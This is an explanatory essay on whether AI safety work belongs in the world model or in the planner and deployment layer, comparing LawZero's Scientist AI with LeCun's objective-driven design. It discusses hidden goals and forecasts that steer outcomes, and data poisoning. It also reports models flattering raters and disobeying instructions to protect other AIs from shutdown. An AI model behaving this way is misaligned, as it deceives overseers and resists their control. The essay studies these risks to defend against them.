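# Whether AI safety effort belongs in the world model or in the planner and deployment layer

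## The world model, the planner and the deployment layer

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given a proposed action. *H-JEPA* (2026), a paper on planning from images, traces the idea back at least to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Researchers have mostly wanted world models for planning, because a machine that can predict the results of its actions can test them in the model before taking them. A planner does this by searching over possible actions and picking the sequence whose predicted outcome scores best. A world model only makes predictions until it is combined with a planner to form part of an agent.

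Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern deep learning, both want to build AI around a world model and promise safety by design, but their designs differ. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit, and its Scientist AI is a predictor that its designers want to keep free of goals. LeCun's objective-driven AI includes a planner from the start, and its safety comes from the objectives that the planner works under. According to *From language models to world models*, an overview by the French data-protection authority CNIL, LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at AMI, a Paris startup.

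If a predictor becomes an agent only when someone attaches a planner, safety work could make the predictor more honest, or it could improve the score that the planner optimises, the checks on the system's outputs, or the control over who may attach a planner.

### One predictor, two uses

A water-treatment plant, for example, doses its water with enough chlorine to kill microbes but must stay within a legal limit. The harmful event in this example is chlorine at the tap above that limit, say 4 milligrams per litre. The plant's world model takes the present state *s* (chlorine readings, flow, temperature, tank levels) and an action *a* (a pump setting for the next ten minutes), and predicts the next state, ŝ = f(s, a). To look an hour ahead, the software runs the model six times, using each prediction as the next starting state.

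An operator can use this model to answer questions, such as what the chlorine level at the tap will be at six o'clock if the pump settings stay the same. The model returns a number, and the operator decides what to do about it.

A planner can use the same model to run the pumps. For that it needs a cost function: a score that it minimises, with lower values for outcomes its designers prefer. A simple one is the squared gap between the predicted chlorine level and a target of 1 milligram per litre. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 after an hour at a low pump setting, 1.1 at a medium setting and 2.3 at a high one. The costs come out at 0.36, 0.01 and 1.69, so the planner picks medium. Here is the whole loop:

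```
every ten minutes:
    state = read_sensors()
    plans = propose_pump_schedules()
    best  = the plan with the lowest cost(predict(state, plan))
    set_pumps(first step of best)
```

The same call, `predict(state, plan)`, is used to answer the operator's question and to run the planner's search, and the predictor works the same way in both cases. The last line of the code makes the system act. If that line printed `best` on a screen instead, the system would only give advice, which the operator may or may not take.

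Engineers call this loop model predictive control, and it is decades older than today's neural-network world models. The planner carries out only the first step of its plan and then plans again, because a new sensor reading is better than an old prediction. In the neural-network versions, the planner often minimizes the distance to a goal. *UniJEPA* (2026), for instance, encodes an image of the goal and sums the squared distances between that encoding and the predicted state at each step of the plan.

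The line that proposes plans usually cannot list every possible plan. Ten possible pump settings over six steps already make a million schedules, and a robot arm has a continuum of movements, so planners sample instead. One common approach, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of random plans, scores them with the model, keeps the best few, draws the next batch from around those, and repeats.

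Everything in the loop except `predict` is a scaffold, meaning ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and determines how its outputs are used. The deployment layer is wider and includes everything between a trained model and the world: the surrounding code, the checks on outputs, the tools and the rules on who has access. At the plant, it includes the operator's login and the cable to the pumps. A planner added after training also belongs to this layer, but its cost function needs separate treatment because LeCun puts most of the safety there.

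### The loop on a real robot

Researchers have run almost exactly this loop on robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) starts from a model trained to predict the missing parts of videos. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of world model LeCun favours. It predicts a compact representation of what comes next rather than individual pixels. At this stage the model had no input for actions, so a planner could not have used it.

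The researchers then froze the image encoder and trained a new predictor, of about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm together with the arm's recorded positions. The data had no rewards and no labels for the arm's task or whether it had succeeded. The resulting model predicts what happens to the scene when the arm moves.

The robot was given its goal only after training, as a photograph. The planner searched for movements whose predicted result was closest to the photograph, made the first movement, then observed the result and planned again. In simple reaching tasks, it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the target on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Changing the photograph changes what the robot does without changing the model's weights. The researchers had to limit each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger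 ones were too unlike the model's training data, so even in this small case they had to attend to the planner as well as the model.

This only partly supports the idea that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent without retraining it. The original video model needed another round of training, though the 62 hours of footage this required is a small obstacle. Once a model accepts actions as input, turning it into an agent only requires code. A predictor that takes questions in ordinary language may not need the extra training, because the question can include the proposed action.

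Not every developer separates the world model from the planner. *LeWAM* (2026) trains the representation, the prediction of what actions do and a policy (a direct mapping from situations to actions) together in one stage, with about 17 million parameters. One reason is that a representation learned separately can lose details that matter for control. A system like this never exists as a predictor alone, so its developers can't decide later whether to make it act. *LeWAM* also reports faster planning, which is a reason to expect more such designs. The discussion below of leaving the planner off applies only to developers who keep the world model and planner separate.

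### The parts of the two programmes

LawZero separates the world model from the planner and deployment layer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its current design. The trained core, called the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns a probability that the statement is true. It is trained to give the probabilities that the evidence supports, and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. A helper, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. A scaffold calls both components and may use other tools. Before an answer is released, a guardrail check uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with staying silent, and withholds the answer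 if the increase is too large. If the larger system needs to act, it does so through the scaffold's code, which people can read and audit.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the six modules of LeCun's architecture. Perception estimates the present state from sensors. The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what comes next. The cost module reduces a predicted state to a single number, the agent's "discomfort". It consists of an intrinsic cost, which designers fix and training cannot alter, and a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The actor is the planner, which searches for the action sequence with the lowest estimated future cost and outputs the first action. A short-term memory holds states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

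Two years later, in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) presented the same architecture more simply and said its multi-step form is identical to model predictive control. He separated the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail objectives, which are fixed safety terms that the planner must satisfy while it searches.

| Job | Scientist AI | Objective-driven AI | At the water plant |
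|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the present | Context given with each query | Perception | Sensor readings |
| Predict | Predictor, with the Explainer's help | World model | Chlorine at the tap in an hour |
| Score outcomes | Explicit criteria in the scaffold | Intrinsic cost and critic | Gap from the target level |
| Choose actions | A scaffold, if someone builds one that acts | Actor | Pump schedule |
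| Prevent harm | Guardrail check before release | Guardrail objectives during the search | The 4 milligram limit |
| Remember between steps | Nothing in the Predictor; the scaffold may keep records | Short-term memory | The plant's log |
| Set up for a task | The wording of the query | Configurator | Switching from normal running to a pipe flush |

The two designs share few terms, but their components correspond fairly well. The most important difference, in the fourth row, is that LeCun's design includes an actor and LawZero's does not. What happens next with LawZero's design therefore depends on who adds an actor and what they add.

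### Why the vacancy matters

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have high intelligence, no goals and very few affordances. But the paper acknowledges that a user could put the missing ingredients back, on purpose or by accident, with a program that repeatedly queries the system about what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carries out the answers. If the program also feeds those answers and new observations into the next query, the combined system has memory, although the predictor itself has none.

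Unlike the pump loop, this has no cost function and no explicit search. The goal is in the wording of the question, and the plan comes from the system's knowledge of how agents behave. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, would close that route by refusing questions about what agents would do. It says this rule might nearly suffice for a public interface if combined with a requirement that users ask only for facts and a filter for harmful queries. But the pump loop's questions would satisfy both the rule and the facts-only requirement, because they are about what the chlorine level in the water will be under a given schedule. Only the harm filter could block them, and a filter that blocked every such question would leave the operator without a forecast. The overview also says that access to the system will need restriction and regulation.

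The 2026 safety case has the same boundary. Bengio and colleagues write that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", but the guarantees do not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it, or deliberate misuse. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that announced the paper, lists agentic extensions as a direction of the organisation's current research.

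The argument is that a strong predictor able to evaluate hypothetical actions already contains much of what is hard to build in an agent, and the rest can be a few lines of code. Whether a particular copy is agentic therefore depends on what people deploy around it, which even good training cannot determine by itself. Safety work on the predictor alone may leave the outcome up to whoever writes the surrounding code.

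The weakest step is probably the claim that "a few lines of code" are enough. This holds for the plant, where the actions are pump settings and random sampling will find a decent schedule. It holds less well for running a company or a research programme, where most of the difficulty is thinking of a good plan and there is no obvious list to sample from. A predictor that estimates how likely a plan is to work does not automatically supply the plan. However, LawZero's own design includes a component that proposes statements for the Predictor to judge, and today's language models readily produce plans, so a determined developer has a source of proposals. The loop also needs a way to act on the world, such as the cable to the pumps, and that access is often easier to withhold than the code.

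The predictor matters because every other layer relies on it. Suppose the model forecasts 1.1 milligrams for a schedule that will really produce 5. The schedule then passes both the cost function and a guardrail check that relies on the same forecast. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 5 milligrams, but the designers wrote a cost function that counts only surviving microbes. The planner chooses the schedule anyway, because its score doesn't penalize the 5 milligrams. In a third case, the forecast and the official planner are both fine, but a contractor with a login attaches a second planner to cut the chemicals bill. This planner holds chlorine down for most of the day and makes up for it with one large dose at night. All three faults can put water over the limit at the same tap, and repairing one layer does not necessarily help with a fault in another.

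The disagreement is about where additional effort would do the most good, since nobody in this debate proposes to neglect any layer entirely. LawZero has its scaffold and guardrail check, and Meta AI's account of LeCun's plan describes learning the world model as perhaps the main challenge for AI over the coming decades. Suppose the plant has money for one more engineer for a year, who could improve the forecasts, rewrite the cost function, build a check that blocks dangerous schedules, or restrict who can send commands to the pumps. The best assignment is the one that most reduces the probability of chlorine exceeding the limit, and that depends on the state of the other three. If the forecasts are accurate to a tenth of a milligram but anybody on the office network can control the pumps, a year spent on better forecasts would reduce that probability very little.

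## Training the world model to report honest probabilities

An engineer who spends the year on the plant's forecasts should want more than calibration. If the tap goes over the limit on 2% of nights, a model that outputs 2% every night is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use it to tell which nights are riskier. The Predictor's target is stricter because each answer has to reflect all the available evidence. Bengio and colleagues' method starts with the text the Predictor learns from.

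### Separating claims from facts

Suppose a resident posts on the town's forum, "The chlorine at the tap went over 4 milligrams per litre on Tuesday night." An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word of such posts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the model computes how likely a text is to continue in a given way, which is different from how likely the text is to be true.

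Before training, LawZero's pipeline would rewrite the post as something like "A resident wrote on the town forum on Wednesday that the chlorine at the tap went over 4 milligrams per litre on Tuesday night." Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation. The new record is a communication act that includes the source, venue and time, and it is true even if the resident was wrong. Factual observations, the other kind of record, cover direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Everything else defaults to a communication act, including text that makes no claim. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello, and "ignore all previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words.

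The default matters because one filing error does much more harm than the other. If the pipeline files a good measurement as a mere claim, the Predictor loses a little evidence. But if it files the resident's claim as a fact, the claim's probability becomes 1 and no later evidence can lower it, because training treats every record as true. Sensor logs need care too, since a drifting sensor can display 3.1 when the water holds 4.6. "The sensor displayed 3.1" is therefore a safer record than "the chlorine was 3.1".

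Contextualisation still has to be built, since Bengio and colleagues specify its requirements but give no finished algorithm. The boundary between factual statements and communication acts also looks unsettled. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but under the rule in the same post, a journal article making that claim would be a communication act. After Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), a listener asked how the pipeline would cope with people who plant false text online to corrupt the training data. Bengio proposed attributing such text to its website and date, so that a planted lie would count only as evidence that the site published it. That doesn't help if the attacker can fool the program that rewrites the text, and the 2026 paper leaves such attacks to future work.

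### Inferring whether the claim is true

The rewriting turns the truth of the resident's sentence into a latent variable, which the model never observes and has to infer from what it does observe. The resident may have written the post because the chlorine went over the limit, because they misread a test strip, or because they are in a dispute with the water company.

Bayes' rule weighs these possibilities. Say the tap goes over the limit on 2% of nights, a post like this follows 60% of such nights, and it follows 3% of ordinary nights. Then:

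```
P(over the limit | post) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.29
```

The post raises the probability from 2% to 29%. If a hundred accounts copy it, and would have done so whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 29%. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about an internet flooded with pages claiming the Earth is flat. An ordinary model learns to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualised data learns more about the people who make it.

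The Bayesian posterior is the result of doing this for every statement at once. Bengio and colleagues write it as Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), which is the probability of a statement y in context x after updating a broad prior P₀ on a dataset Dₙ of n records. The prior covers causal models of the world and might, for instance, favour those with short descriptions. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly at this scale, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. The paper requires a training objective that reaches zero only when Q equals the posterior on every query. The posterior counts as honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on the effect the answer will have. It can still be wrong, since the honest answer may be 3% if all the plant's sensors missed Tuesday's spike.

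Nearly all text consists of communication acts, so the Predictor might get little practice with statements of plain fact, the form people's questions will take. The paper's solution is to require that whenever a record asserts X, the Predictor includes "X is true" among the possible explanations for the record. To predict that the resident would write the post, the Predictor has to assign a probability to the chlorine having gone over, and training adjusts that probability along with the rest.

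Bengio and colleagues then assume that facts will usually be the best explanations, because a single fact can account for many records. A spike on Tuesday would explain the post, a complaint about the smell and a technician's overtime. The assumption seems right where measurements are plentiful. But a rumour can also account for many posts, and where nobody measures anything, the records may fit "people here believe it" about as well as "it is true".

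### Averaging over explanations

The Predictor can answer in a single pass, or more slowly with the Explainer's help. For Tuesday night, the Explainer might propose the statement "the dosing valve stuck open". Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a 30% probability, and gives a spike an 85% probability if the valve stuck and 5% if it didn't. The slower answer is the weighted average, 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.29. In the full system, the Explainer proposes several sets of statements, the Predictor supplies their truth values, and the program averages the results. The operator can read the statements as well as the final probability.

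According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Explainer doesn't have to be as neutral as the Predictor, because the Predictor evaluates whatever the Explainer proposes. This holds if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent. The law of total probability applies to any hidden statement, so the slow answer is then 29% whichever explanation comes up. If the probabilities are inconsistent, and the quick answer is 45%, say, then the slow answer can depend on which explanations the Explainer picks, and a biased Explainer could shift the result. The training objective is supposed to penalise such inconsistencies, and the case for trusting the slow route depends on how well it does so.

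### What the paper proves and what it assumes

For safety, the most useful property on offer is epistemic caution, which means rarely being confident where the posterior is not. The definition uses a margin ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. It is epistemically cautious if, for every margin, the share of failures among the questions people actually ask shrinks to zero as training continues. (A model that answered 50% to everything would be perfectly cautious, so the paper asks for accuracy as well.)

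Bengio and colleagues prove that the Predictor becomes epistemically cautious if training converges to the posterior on the questions that users will ask. Any failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor and the posterior, and convergence makes gaps of that size vanishingly rare. The proof assumes this convergence, and only experiments can show whether a real network achieves it. The paper also proves that the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior on statements whose truth follows from the data, assuming enough computation, informative enough data and a training objective with the right minimum.

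Other steps have only informal arguments behind them, including the assumptions that facts dominate the explanations and that the Predictor will interpret a sentence the way its author meant it. The paper recommends that developers test both assumptions by putting the same claim in factual form and as reported speech, paraphrasing it, translating it, and checking whether the answers change when they shouldn't. It also suggests gathering evidence by fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data, although the real Predictor would not start from one. These experiments would probably be the cheapest way to find out early if the approach is failing.

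The proved result concerns the share of questions on which the model fails, so after any finite amount of training some rare questions may still get overconfident answers. This matters at the plant. If the operator asks 10,000 routine questions and one about an untried mix of chemicals, a failure on that one barely changes the share. Bengio and colleagues suggest wider confidence intervals for safety-critical uses.

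### Measured coherence and honesty

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the evaluation of each component as work in progress. The one experiment on LawZero's research page found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers mask their internal activations or add noise to them. That result is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but has little to do with contextualisation or calibration.

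*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven ordinary language models already have the consistency that LawZero wants to train in. Each model read short sets of records and gave probabilities in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile factory will close, and a table shows how often each source has been right. The hidden variable is whether one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The records imply a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, which gives a weighted average of 30.7%. A model is coherent if its direct answer about the factory matches the weighted average calculated from its other answers, even if all of its answers are wrong.

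Potash measured the gap between the two in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. The 45% and 29% in the chlorine example are 0.7 apart. Some items came in three wordings, to separate real inconsistency from variation caused by the wording.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Error against the exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
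| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent figure is a root mean square over a subset of items, so it can exceed the average gap. It is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

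The two best models' answers are consistent to within 2 percentage points on average, without LawZero's kind of training. Among the other models, equal gaps in consistency can have different causes. GLM's answers vary with the wording of the question, so averaging them across several wordings would remove much of its gap. Gemini's gap persists across wordings and differs from item to item, so neither averaging nor a fixed correction would remove it. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help either. GPT used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900.

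Coherence is much easier to get than accuracy. GPT's error against the exact probability is four times its coherence gap. Across all the models, direct answers were off by 0.09 when the records stated every probability and by 0.69 when the records used words such as "usually", or about 17 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. Part of that larger error is only disagreement about what number "usually" stands for, but it still matters because most real-world evidence comes in words.

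Averaging over the hidden variable brought a model closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. This counts against LawZero's design but doesn't refute it, because the models had no training for the task and Potash chose the hidden variables, whereas LawZero would use an Explainer. The result does suggest that the benefit of averaging will have to come from the new training.

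The gap is still useful as a warning. Where the two routes differed by more than 0.5, direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as where the routes nearly agreed, although the two best models had only a handful of such cases. Part of this increase follows from arithmetic, since at least one of two distant answers must be wrong. But a scaffold can compute the gap without knowing the right answer, and hold back when the gap is large.

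Potash invented the names in the records so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The questions were unfamiliar in that sense, but the prompt always contained the evidence needed. A forecaster who meets a new kind of question must notice that the evidence is missing, which is harder. The Predictor's guarantee covers such questions only if convergence extends to them, and Bengio and colleagues themselves say that a network's quick answers may be "brittle out of distribution", meaning unreliable on inputs unlike the training data.

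Tests of assistants' honesty give some support to LawZero's decision to build honesty into the training target. *Self Transparency Failures in Expert Persona LLMs* tested 16 models instructed to play a human expert and recorded how often they disclosed that they were AI. Telling them to prioritise honesty did not fix their failure to disclose. Giving them explicit permission to disclose raised the rate from 23.7% to 65.8%. The author attributes this to the models following instructions without having learned honesty as a principle. If so, whether an operator can rely on an assistant's honesty depends on the wording of its prompt.

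### Knowledge that the model does not report

A model can give well-calibrated answers and still contain information that those answers don't reflect. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge, the ELK in the title of Bengio's talk. A network's activations might encode that the dosing valve stuck, even though the network answers as a person reading the maintenance log would. This is hard to correct with ordinary training because people can't label examples when they don't know the right answer.

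Bengio and colleagues have a partial reply. Their hidden variables are sentences in the same language as the data, so an operator can ask whether the valve stuck even if no record mentions it. The Explainer's sentences also feed into the final probability. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion makes the probabilities inconsistent, and the training objective penalises that.

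Bengio also argues that, with enough data and computation, people can trust the system when it says with confidence that a statement is true or false, although it may withhold something it knows. The operator can therefore treat "unknown" as unsafe. Withheld knowledge then makes the plant stop its pumps more often than necessary, which reduces usefulness but not safety. Future harms are uncertain, so Bengio applies the same argument to statements about their probability, such as "The posterior probability of a spike tonight is between 0.90 and 0.95." This statement is about what the data imply, so it is either true or false today.

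The paper concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A network may hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. The meanings of the hidden variables could also drift, so that "the valve stuck open" comes to mean something slightly different inside the model. When a listener asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this one and proposed checking the meanings against those of a normal language model. That should work for valves but will work less well for a concept that the Predictor has discovered and people haven't, since no existing model understands it either. A network could also, in principle, keep its explanations consistent while distorting only the answers that matter for safety. The paper's response is a separate argument that training is unlikely to produce hidden goals.

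### A world model without sentences

Much of this reply depends on language, which LeCun's preferred world models don't use. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun explains that a language model can put a probability on every possible next word because the list of words is finite, but nobody knows how to compute a useful distribution over all possible next frames of a video. A JEPA avoids this problem because its compact representation can leave out details it can't predict. Its basic output is a point in an abstract space, with no probability attached.

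Contextualisation would help little here, because camera footage and sensor readings are closer to measurements than to claims. The engineer would spend the year on two other jobs. The first is building a readout, a small extra model that translates the representation into quantities people care about, such as milligrams of chlorine. The second is estimating how far off each forecast is likely to be. LeCun thinks future systems should be capable of "predicting the reliability of a prediction". The engineer could check these estimates in the usual way, by collecting ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time and counting how often they do.

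The count has to use measured chlorine rather than the model's own representation. JEPA training has a well-known failure called collapse, in which the encoder produces the same output for every input. A collapsed model predicts its own representations perfectly, so it could correctly estimate its error at zero while containing no information about the water. A milder form of this may persist in a good model, where the encoder drops details the model can't predict. A brief spike after a valve fault could be one of them. The forecast and its error estimate would then both look fine, but the readout couldn't recover the spike from the representation.

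A readout also makes latent knowledge harder to reach because it needs labelled examples. The engineer can build a readout for chlorine, which has a sensor, but not for stuck valves if nobody has ever logged one. LawZero is betting that language will generalise to questions outside the data, but a JEPA trained only on video has no language to draw on.

LeCun and Bengio would also use an estimate of uncertainty differently. LeCun links it to curiosity. If a system is unsure what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as infants do when they drop toys from a highchair. Bengio advises that an action shouldn't go ahead if the AI isn't sure whether it is harmful. At the plant, LeCun's learner would try an untested pump setting with an uncertain forecast, while LawZero's guardrail check would block it. A curious learner therefore needs another safeguard,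 such as a test tank or a fixed limit on what it may try, before anyone connects it to the town's water.

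## Keeping hidden goals out of the world model

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still steer events. Suppose a water company publishes a forecast each afternoon of the probability that the pressure in the mains will fail that evening. On days when it publishes 10%, residents carry on as usual and the pressure fails 10% of the time. On days when it publishes 97%, everybody fills the bathtub before dinner, and the extra demand makes the pressure fail 97% of the time.

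Now suppose the developers keep training the model on how its published forecasts turned out, scoring each one by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the pressure failed, 0 if it held). The 10% forecasts have an average error of 0.09 and the 97% forecasts 0.03, because a near-certain event is easier to forecast. Training would push the model towards emptying the mains, although nobody asked for that or wrote it into the code.

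That is a small example of a hidden goal, meaning goal-directed behaviour that training produced but designers never specified. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit agency, and preventing it is the second purpose of their work on the Predictor, after accuracy.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) traces the hidden goals of today's models to both stages of their training. Developers first train a model to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, and the model picks up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and a model can score well with human raters by flattering them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio says imitation is still a big part of the problem. He points to models that disobey instructions to protect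 other AI systems from shutdown. Doing so has no obvious benefit for their assigned task, but a person might do the same for their own kind. This explanation is plausible, but others are possible.

Contextualisation is LawZero's answer to imitation. Its answer to reward is a restriction on the training process.

### What training may use

Consequence-invariance requires that training never favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have if deployed. It applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

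The last of these is easy to break by accident. Suppose the plant's engineer runs two checkpoints for a month each and keeps the one with the smaller forecast error. That checkpoint may have done better because its alarming forecasts frightened the operators into holding the pumps steady, in which case the engineer has selected for steering.

| Training may | Training may not |
|---|---|
| Teach the Predictor what will happen if the operator sees a given forecast | Reward a forecast for what the operator did after seeing it |
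| Choose checkpoints by their fit to a fixed set of old records | Choose checkpoints by their error after deployment |
| Put last month's readings into a larger dataset for a new training run | Feed those readings back into the run that produced the forecasts |
| Leave it to the guardrail check to withhold a harmful answer | Reward the Predictor for answers that avert harm |

The final row matters because a Predictor rewarded for keeping chlorine low could learn to exaggerate its forecasts, and nobody could then trust them. The ban also covers consequences that are only hypothetical during training. In his 2025 talk, Bengio explained that a model could otherwise work out how biased answers would reduce its future errors, for example by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

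Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build this. One part of the objective fits explanations to past records, and the other works out future consequences from those explanations. The software stops corrections to the second part from changing the first. They have not yet shown that this design satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

The third row is less reassuring than it looks. The paper also rules out letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors, but a company does this when it drops one Predictor after a bad year and keeps another after a good one. Almost any business would probably do the same. This pressure is much weaker than millions of training updates, so it probably matters less than reinforcement learning would. But the property still depends partly on how an organisation behaves, which nobody can determine from the training code.

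### The random walk

Formally, a Predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the future events in a question never changes its answer, provided the relabelling leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. Because a real network makes errors that break this symmetry and won't have the property exactly, they place the requirement on the training process instead. An update from one Predictor to another must be just as likely as the same update between their relabelled versions.

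Their example is a marker that moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The Predictor announces the probability that the next step is to the right, and its announcement sets that probability, so if it announces 70%, the marker steps right with probability 70%. This works only between 25% and 75%, but any forecast in that range is accurate, so the Predictor can steer the marker without losing accuracy.

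Now swap left and right. If the prior treats a forecast and its mirror image as equally likely, as the example assumes, the swap changes no prior probability. Invariance then requires the forecast of a right step at position *z* to equal the forecast of a left step at −*z*. Write b(z) for the forecast of a right step minus one half:

```
b(−z) = −b(z), and so b(0) = 0
```

To drive the marker to +3 from any starting position, a Predictor would have to announce more than 50% at every position left of +3, including +1, 0 and −1. But if it announces 75% at +1, the symmetry forces it to announce 25% at −1, which pushes the marker away from +3. At 0 it has to announce exactly 50%. An invariant Predictor therefore cannot drive the marker to +3 from every starting position.

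The symmetry rule gives no such protection against a target at 0. A Predictor that announces 75% everywhere left of 0 and 25% everywhere right of it obeys the rule and still holds the marker near 0. The rule would also allow a pull towards +3 on the right if there were an equal pull towards −3 on the left. It forbids only a preference between mirror-image outcomes, not steering in general.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the world outside the example. Bengio and colleagues say the protection grows with the number of symmetries that would move the target, and that they have not analysed this. A town's water supply has no obvious symmetry that swaps 5 milligrams of chlorine with 1 milligram. They also say the property is difficult to test from a model's behaviour, so for now it is mainly a specification for whoever writes the training code.

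### The safety bound

Training that does not favor a harmful Predictor might still produce one by chance. Bengio and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability of this.

First they fix a harmful event. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail check raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers anything. Then they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures the distance from the Bayesian posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialisation, when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share within a band. At every step of training:

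```
P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

The proof takes a few lines. In each band, the share after training is at most C_bad times the share before, and the share before is at most R_shell. An average over the bands can't exceed the largest of them, so it is at most C_bad times R_shell. The hard part is establishing the values of C_bad and R_shell, neither of which anyone has measured. LawZero describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

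Some invented values show how much the bound depends on C_bad. Suppose R_shell is 10⁻⁹, so that one Predictor in a billion is dangerous. If training can multiply that share by 10³, the bound is 10⁻⁶. If training can multiply it by 10⁸, the bound is 0.1, and one training run in ten could end badly. Once the product reaches 1, the bound is uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1.

#### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

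The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by playing at random. If about one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred good moves, the chance is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper also gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong "safe" verdicts for each user, and that 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper, the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

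At the plant, by contrast, one forecast that is too low can cause the harmful event, chlorine above 4 milligrams, in a single night. By the same reasoning, R_shell would be about 1%. The bound is meant for harms such as a year of slow contamination during which every forecast looks normal.

These tiny numbers also depend mostly on the assumption that errors are independent, but neural networks' errors tend to come in clusters. A network that has wrongly learned that one reservoir's sensor reads high will underestimate every spike from that reservoir. If 1% of networks have learned this, then about 1% make all the resulting errors, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie in directions where the network can vary with little increase in loss. They would reply that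 broad errors usually do increase loss and move a Predictor into a worse band. But R_shell takes the worst band, so the simple bound still fails to account for clustered errors. An appendix gives a sharper version that treats each band separately.

#### Why training might not make them common

Consequence-invariance supports a small C_bad. Training depends on quantities such as the loss, its gradients and its curvature, none of which is labeled for harm. It would concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if one of these quantities happened to correlate with danger. Rewarding a model for outcomes in the world would give such a correlation a direct way to arise.

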